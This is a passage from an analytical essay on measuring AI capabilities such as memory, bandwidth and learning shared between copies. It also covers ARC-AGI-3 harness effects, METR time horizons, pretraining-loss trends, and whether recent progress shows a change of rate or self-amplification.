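| Lasting memory | Bits kept, and half-life in days | Up to 240 billion bits, usually fixed after training | About 1 billion bits, with new learning every day | Questions about new facts after days of other work |
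| Input and output bandwidth | Bits per second | Reads 60,000, writes 200 | Reads 24, speaks 15 to 39 | Facts recovered correctly per second of reading |
| Bandwidth between copies | Bits per second | 200 in written messages, about 800,000 by copying working memory | 15 to 39 by speech | Change in a group's score when only the channel changes |
| Shared learning | Share of one learner's gain that another shows without practice | Up to 100% if weights are copied | No direct copying | Second learner's score before and after sharing |

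### Working memory

A language model's working memory is its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces the next token. Leading models have offered windows of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, since 2024. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) estimates that human working memory holds about four items. An item can be something large and familiar, such as a standard chess opening, so this estimate can't be converted into tokens.

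Text can also be in the window without affecting the answer. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi et al., 2025) tested for this by hiding one fact in a long text and asking a question that shared no key words with it. For example, the text says that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks who has been to Dresden. Every model had an advertised window of at least 128,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens most scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Newer models probably do better, but the same method can measure their usable window, which is the longest text on which a model keeps, for instance, 90% of its short-text score.

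Finding one fact is easier than working with many. In a harder test, which suits both people and AI, the test-taker reads a list of several quantities, follows changes to them one at a time and then reports their final values.

### Lasting memory

*How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) used measured rates of learning and forgetting to estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) reports that language models can store up to about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 120 billion parameters could hold about 240 times Landauer's estimate for an adult.

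Developers usually fix a model's weights once training ends. Information the model receives after that is lost when it leaves the context window, unless other software saves it. A model may therefore lack a colleague's name from the day before, even though it contains far more information than any person remembers.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a test for this. The tester gives the system some facts, waits different numbers of days and fits an exponential curve to its declining scores. The memory score is then:

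memory = ½ × (e^(−λ/λ_max) + recall)

Here λ is the rate of forgetting, λ_max is the fastest rate the tester will tolerate, and recall is the share of logged facts the system can retrieve. If the shortest tolerable half-life is 30 days, a system with a half-life of 60 days forgets at half the maximum rate, so the first term is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. If it retrieves 80% of logged facts, it scores 0.70.

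The formula has two weaknesses. A system that forgets everything overnight but searches its logs perfectly still scores 0.5, and a system that remembers ten facts can score as high as one that remembers ten million.

### Bandwidth in and out

English text carries about one bit of information per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them. This estimate goes back to Claude Shannon. A token is about four characters, so a model that reads 15,000 tokens per second takes in about 60,000 bits per second. If it writes 50 tokens per second, it produces about 200 bits per second. A person who reads 240 words per minute takes in about 24 bits per second.

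Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) compared 17 languages in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* and found that speech carries about 39 bits per second on average. Languages spoken faster carried less information per syllable. The character method gives only about 15 bits per second, mainly because it uses more context, which makes speech more predictable, while Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable from only the one before it.

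*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that human behaviour in general runs at about 10 bits per second. For example, someone typing 120 words a minute presses ten keys a second, and each key carries one bit. The senses take in around a billion bits per second, so the brain discards almost all of its input before acting.

The usable rate depends on how much of the input the system can use, not on the reading speed its maker reports. Suppose a model reads 1,000 random four-digit codes, each with its own label, in ten seconds. Each code carries 13.3 bits. If the model then gives the right code for 90% of a random sample of labels, it has taken in about 1,200 bits per second.

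Genewein and colleagues expect the form and scale of AI's interfaces with the world to matter greatly, but leave them out of their forecasts.

### What changed in the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, showed that memory can greatly affect a measure of intelligence. At each step the AI receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but it isn't told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves it makes on each level with the median for people who completed that level. To get a perfect score, the AI must complete every level in no more moves than that median.

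ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores of only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, although it had already solved open problems in mathematics.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the software around the model, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model could see at most the last 42 grids, and some games run past 700.

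OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of its history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The first row of the table comes from those public games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, ran the evaluations for the other rows. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results in the last two rows.

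| Model | Standard setup | Reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

On the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that its score on this setup depended heavily on how much it reasoned before each move, rising from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. When it kept its reasoning state, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of effort, even with reasoning switched off. On games it solved with both setups, it was about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens when it kept its state. It also needed fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels.

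Astra could build on earlier conclusions instead of reconstructing them, but it was no better at thinking about a single position, because the weights were the same in both columns. Small losses of memory compound, as small errors do on a long task. If a game requires eight discoveries and the model has a 70% chance of remembering each one when it needs it, it remembers all eight only 6% of the time. At 95%, that rises to 66%.

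Someone who looked only at the scores could therefore mistake a change of setup for a jump in intelligence. In ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's entries go from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, but the first figure comes from the standard setup and the second from the one that kept the reasoning state. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to OpenAI's use of the higher figure ("harness" usually means the software around a model). That headline goes too far, because the score on the standard setup alone rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, more than half of the total rise.

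Better software had also brought models close to a perfect score before Astra existed. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% with the standard setup. Part of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at higher effort and keeping the better result.

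François Chollet, who devised the test, would probably not accept that result. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software built for the benchmark but allows general settings that every customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost.

The choice of setup can change which model comes first. Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, but ARC Prize lists that model's best score as 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra's 100%. The standard setup is better for comparing models because they all get the same interface. Keeping the reasoning state is closer to the human testers' conditions, since they did not lose their train of thought after each move.

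OpenAI's products already retained the model's reasoning and used compaction, so their users saw no jump in capability when the benchmark score tripled. But if developers found a new kind of memory that let existing models learn on the job for months, deployed AI might suddenly become far more capable, and a forecaster who tracked only model releases would miss the cause.

### How copies share what they learn

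A server may send each request to a different copy of a model, so keeping the reasoning state between requests amounts to transferring one copy's memory to another. Developers can share learning between copies in three main ways.

With **replayed experience**, many copies of an agent act and store what happened, and a learner trains on the combined record. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) used 360 copies of an agent to play Atari games. A single learner trained most often on the moves whose results it had predicted worst, then sent its updated weights back to the copies.

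With **averaged updates**, each copy works out how its own experience should change the weights, and all of them apply the mean:

new weights = old weights + (change₁ + change₂ + … + change_N) ÷ N

If three copies average their proposed changes of +0.06, +0.02 and −0.02 to a weight of 0.50, all three end up with 0.52. Averaging works well for lessons that many copies have learned, but if only one copy in a thousand has learned a lesson, the resulting change to the weights shrinks to a thousandth of its size. The copies do not have to average often. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues trained a language model on eight groups of machines that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality.

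**Copied memory states** transfer what a copy has in its working memory. Suppose this takes 250 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a large model. After reading 100,000 tokens, a copy holds 25 gigabytes, which a link of 400 gigabits per second can move in half a second. A second copy would need about seven seconds to read the same text. Those 25 gigabytes contain only the information in the text, about 400,000 bits, so the usable rate is about 800,000 bits per second. This is far below the link's advertised rate but 4,000 times as fast as writing messages.

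A raw memory state is generally useful only to a copy with the same weights. Saved files are more flexible because a different model could read them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using an open-source model on a single graphics card, without any training on the test games.

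People cannot share what they learn this way. Transmitting Landauer's billion bits at 39 bits per second would take almost ten months of nonstop speech, even if the listener forgot nothing. The weights of a model with 120 billion parameters take up about 240 gigabytes, which the same link could copy in five seconds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, considers this kind of sharing a major advantage of digital minds over biological ones.

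A researcher can measure shared learning by training one copy of an AI system on a task, sharing what it learned with a second copy that has never practised the task, and testing the second copy. If the first copy's score rose from 20% to 80% and the second's then rises from 20% to 65%, three-quarters of the gain has carried over.

### Why watching is not always enough

Learning from another agent's actions is much less reliable than copying its weights. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two networks of the same design on the same Atari experience, in the same order. Only one network chose the moves, and the two otherwise differed only in their random starting weights. In many games, the passive network played far worse. It could overrate a move that the active network seldom made, and it couldn't correct the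 error by trying the move. Letting it play a modest amount itself closed much of the gap.

A record of actions can also leave out what the actor knew. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. The record shows the expert opening each door about half the time, so an imitator learns to pick at random. It may even treat its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, because the expert's choice always matched the location. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) analyses this error and calls it self-delusion. A copy of the expert's memory would have included the prize's location.

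An AI that watches people at work therefore cannot be sure of acquiring their skills, however much video it can take in per second.

### Lawrence's case for narrow bandwidth

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, doubts that human intelligence can be separated from its limits. *Living Together* (2017) compares how much a system can compute with how much it can communicate. A computer can send about a billion bits per second and a person about 100, although the brain performs an enormous amount of computation. People therefore have to choose what matters, compress it into concepts and guess what the listener already understands. On this view, limited bandwidth is one cause of deep abstraction, and a mind that could transmit everything would have less reason to develop it.

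Astra's games partly support this. In the standard setup, where it kept only its notes, it invented a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, rules and plans, and ARC Prize found these notes more precise and dense than those of other models. But it scored much higher when it kept its reasoning state, so the pressure to compress did not make up for the lost memory.

A narrow communication channel is not enough to produce abstraction, since mice can communicate even less than people and are worse at abstraction. It may not be necessary either. Training already forces a model to compress, because it has to predict far more text than its weights can store. Developers can also limit how much a high-bandwidth system passes on, but people cannot widen their own channel.

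Lawrence's argument is stronger when applied to groups, because agents that exchange only brief conclusions are less likely to settle on one approach too early. A researcher could test both versions of the argument by limiting the same model to notes of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, then comparing its results on new games. If Lawrence is right, the model should sometimes understand a new game best with the 100-token limit.

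### Two attempts at a single scale

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. These include working memory, storing new memories, retrieving knowledge and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, but neither scored any points for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a very long context window can disguise this gap.

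Chojecki's scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by the energy they use. It also has ten dimensions, including autonomy, memory, coordination and economic output, but it combines them with a weighted geometric mean, so low scores reduce the total more than they would in an ordinary average. With equal weights, a system that scores 0.9 on nine dimensions and 0.1 on the tenth gets 0.72 instead of 0.82. A single zero makes the total zero. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined their scores this way, GPT-5 would have received 0 instead of 57.

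Both scales lose information above their chosen standard. Hendrycks and colleagues stop awarding points once a system matches a well-educated adult, so a model that could track 5,000 changing values might score no higher than one that could track five. Chojecki allows a higher ceiling, such as the performance of an expert team, but then cuts the score off:

score = (result − baseline) ÷ (target − baseline), limited to between 0 and 1

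If the baseline is 20 tasks an hour and an expert team completes 100, a system that completes 60 scores 0.5. Scores are capped at 1, so systems that complete 100 and 100,000 tasks both score 1. Chojecki also measures self-improvement as the growth in capability per unit of resources that the AI decides to use. If a tester calculates that growth from capped scores, the measured growth falls to zero once the score reaches 1, even if the system is still improving.

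Neither scale has a separate dimension for bandwidth or for pooling what copies have learned. Two systems could both earn full marks even if one could teach a million copies in seconds and the other could teach none. That difference could decide whether a group of copies meets the standard for ASI. Researchers who want to follow AI beyond human level therefore need the uncapped figures in their original units, even though tokens, bits per second and days cannot be added into a single score.

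## Testing the record of AI progress for a jump or a change of rate

The scores of past models can show whether AI progress has jumped or sped up. The usual method is to forecast later results twice, once assuming a single rate of progress and once assuming two, and see which forecast is more accurate.

### The procedure

1. Choose a series that can keep moving after AI passes human level, not a test with a maximum score.
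2. Fit one rate to the whole series, as a straight line. If the quantity grows by a percentage each year, fit the line to its logarithm.
3. Fit two rates with a break between them, and let the level jump at the break.
4. Use both versions to predict later results that played no part in the fitting.
5. If two rates predict better, look for causes other than faster underlying progress.

The fourth step is necessary because two lines always fit past data at least as well as one. A commenter on the forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raised this objection, noting that an analyst could use the second line just to match the last result exactly. Matching that result does not help predict results the analyst has not seen.

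| Other cause | How it can look like faster progress | Check |
|---|---|---|
| New task set | AI finds the new tasks easier than their length suggests | Run old models on the new tasks |
| More spending | Each answer uses much more computing power | Compare growth in cost with growth in the score |
| New training method | One improvement raises the rate for a while | See whether each company sped up when it adopted the method |
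| Release timing | Companies release models more often, or release several years' gains together | Use the best score available on each day, and training dates where known |

A new training method can also cause a real change of rate. Finding one explains the change but does not make it disappear.

### Joining separate tests into one scale

Few benchmarks cover the whole record, because early models get nearly everything wrong and later ones get nearly everything right. Ho and colleagues address this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) with a method called benchmark stitching. They use the scores of models that took two different tests to work out how much harder one test is than the other, then put all the results on one scale.

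Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for an index of mathematical ability:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1 for every question and an easy test has a difficulty of 0. An old model gets half the easy questions right, so its ability is 0. A later model gets 88% right on the easy test and 12% on a harder one, so its ability is 2 and the harder test's difficulty is 4. A new model that gets half the harder questions right then has an ability of 4. Because the later model took both tests, the old and new models can be compared on one scale even though they never took the same test.

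The resulting scale has no maximum, but its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a ten-point gain may not represent the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Stretching the upper part of the scale could turn a steady rate of progress into a rising one.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four series. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. On three of the series (the index, METR's time horizons and the mathematics scale), the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them heavily with reinforcement learning. The reasoning models started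 higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

The fourth series comes from WeirdML, a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three series that did speed up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

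Epoch AI's latest results, with data up to 1 September 2026, show that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. The published scores are enough to run the test on a small scale. The table shows both versions fitted to record scores from GPT-4 to the end of 2025, along with their predictions for the scores of the four models that set records in 2026.

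| Model | Actual score | Predicted with one line | Predicted with two lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February) | 156.2 | 155.2 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | 158.6 | 156.2 | 157.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 161.7 | 157.9 | 159.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 159.5 | 160.7 |

The two-line version misses by 1.5 points on average and the single line by 2.6. Four results are too few to show which is better, and the single line does fairly well because most of its data come from after the break. Extending the earlier rate of non-reasoning models does much worse. It gives a best score of about 144 in June 2026, almost 19 points below the actual best.

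In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models started 4.7 points above the other line, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

The date of the break is less certain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, put the break in April 2024 for the index and October 2024 for time horizons.

### Time horizons

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and giving the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time people needed for it. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

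In 2025 METR estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 3.6 months. The longest time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026. A time horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every *d* months would reach 2^(20/*d*) hours over those 20 months.

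| Doubling time | Predicted time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 7 hours |
| 4.2 months | 27 hours |
| 3.6 months | 47 hours |

The old rate predicts far too short a time horizon, and METR's new rate predicts one that is too long. One reason is that the 4.2-month doubling time comes from just two measurements, while METR fits a line through many models, and that line need not pass through either measurement. A line with a 3.6-month doubling time that reaches 27 hours in November 2026 would have been at 34 minutes in March 2025. A change of rate partway through would also fit, since six months at the old rate followed by fourteen at the new one lead to 27 hours.

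METR also changed the tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so those tasks could not have measured a horizon of 27 hours. METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones early in 2026, then added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. If the leading model of March 2025 would have managed two hours on the new tasks instead of one, the doubling time between the two end points would be 5.3 months instead of 4.2.

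But the change of tasks in November cannot explain the whole acceleration, because the faster rate had already appeared. After the revision early in the year, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024. The essay forecast that the rate would fall again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of computing costs. METR's November figure does not yet show this slowdown.

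The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, including the uncertainty in human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With an error of that size, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If the error affects all models equally, it does not change the doubling time.

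Making tasks ten times longer for people also does not always make them harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this effect would have made the earlier rate look too fast and cannot explain why progress has been faster since.

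Researchers can check whether higher spending explains the trend by comparing how quickly running costs and the horizon double. If horizons grew tenfold while the cost of each attempt grew a hundredfold, AI would cost ten times as much for each hour of human work, and the trend would be hard to sustain. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* concludes that this probably hasn't happened.

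A new training method is the more likely cause of the acceleration. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that companies were rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning to match the rest of training, and that if the acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year. By November 2026, however, AI was about 13 months ahead. It had reached a time horizon of 27 hours, which it would have reached only around the end of 2027 at a seven-month doubling time.

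One important limit of the measure is that it depends on how long people take to complete tasks. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million. If nobody can complete a task, testers have to guess how long it would take.

Second, the tasks are tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR found a similar weakness in judgment in its own tests. When models tried to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated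 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Pretraining loss

Developers pretrain a language model to predict text before they train it to answer questions. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the average of this number over all the tokens in the test text.

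*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed loss as a common measure of progress. It included OpenAI's own record, measured on the company's private code. The table uses figures reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gives the correct token.

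| Point on OpenAI's scale | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a long text. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct version of a 100-token passage about three million times as probable.

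Loss suits this kind of test because measuring it requires no human graders and human level is not a special point on its scale. However, its minimum is above zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models for METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

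The exact ratio is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend. Thirteen models are also too few for a good test on held-out data. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later speed-up look larger.

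Release timing may explain much of the break. Loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The company then released a model that Brockman described as two years of research coming together, and followed it with larger training runs. If the fall since February is averaged over the two previous years as well, the loss fell by about 0.06 a year. That is slower than the fall of 0.08 in a year or less between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so on this account the flat years were more unusual than the steep fall.

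Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found the same pattern in models that anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, index scores still rose, at about half the rate of the best scores overall.

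Capability scores and loss therefore began improving faster at different times. Capability scores sped up in 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. OpenAI's loss began falling quickly in 2026, but Techkoll reports that METR saw no matching break in either Epoch AI's index or METR's own. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which affects test scores but not loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear because it was already falling.

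### Better algorithms or more computing power

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. Public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high.

Larger training runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's recent gains, though more spending on computing power could still have contributed. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

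How much progress is credited to algorithms rather than computing power also depends partly on the scale at which the algorithms are tested. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new model design cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and 4 in a much larger one. A company that tested the design only at the small scale would credit most of its benefit in the larger run to computing power. Davidson thinks companies probably measure often enough to keep this error small.

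Kaplan's account makes rapid feedback from AI research more plausible, because AI can improve algorithms without waiting for new chip factories. But people also improve algorithms, so the account does not show how much of the progress came from AI.

### Which threshold the record supports

Of the five kinds of threshold, the record best supports a change of rate. Progress on checkable tasks became roughly twice as fast around 2024, as both the index and the time horizons show. The two were built in different ways, but they are not fully independent because both rely heavily on coding.

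The record shows no sign of a sudden jump equal to many years of progress in capability. Reasoning models added about nine months of progress when they arrived, and the time horizon is about 13 months ahead of its old trend after 20 months of faster growth. OpenAI's loss is several years ahead of its old trend, but mainly because that trend was so flat, and the gain was spread over several models.

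Mathematics may be an example of an abrupt effect, since models went from failing at famous open problems to solving several within months. But the loss of OpenAI's models was also falling unusually fast by then, so it is not clear that slow improvement caused this sudden change. A threshold set by definition would not show up on any of these charts.

The changes of rate also do not coincide with human level. The 2024 break came when the longest time horizon was under an hour, two years before OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era. The break in loss came seven months before that announcement.

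Comparing companies gives better evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that progress in OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, but in Anthropic's only in late 2025. When each company sped up, OpenAI's best models were rising from about 129 to 137 points on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic's were between about 147 and 150. If reaching a fixed level of ability had caused the acceleration, both companies should have sped up at about the same score.

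It is too early to tell whether the rate of progress changed in September 2026. If the index began rising twice as fast on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the trend would reach about 174.5 by the end of December. If the rate did not change, Epoch AI's 90% range for a model released then extends up to 176.3. So one model's score would not be enough to detect even a doubling by that date, though several high scores in a row might be.

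### Why fast progress is not evidence of self-amplification

AI is self-amplifying only if its reproduction number R is above 1. In Burtsev's model, extra money or staff can speed up progress without changing R.

The shape of the progress curve is better evidence about self-amplification than its steepness, because self-amplification should keep raising the rate of progress unless delays or shortages hold it back. The record score on Epoch AI's index rose by 14.8 points a year from the first reasoning model to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from then to June 2026. That looks like one change of rate followed by steady progress, but it does not rule out self-amplification. The index might understate gains at the top of its scale, and Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well as two straight lines.

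The main dispute is over Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. METR guesses that AI caused most of it. But nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both accelerations if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) thinks Anthropic's scores fit a jump when it developed its larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, partly because the company used those models in its research.

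METR saw internal evidence that the others did not, but acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second acceleration at the same company, without a new training method or a larger budget, would be much better evidence of self-amplification. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027, which would be one opportunity to look for such an acceleration. Outsiders could interpret that acceleration only if OpenAI also published how much its staff and computing power had grown.
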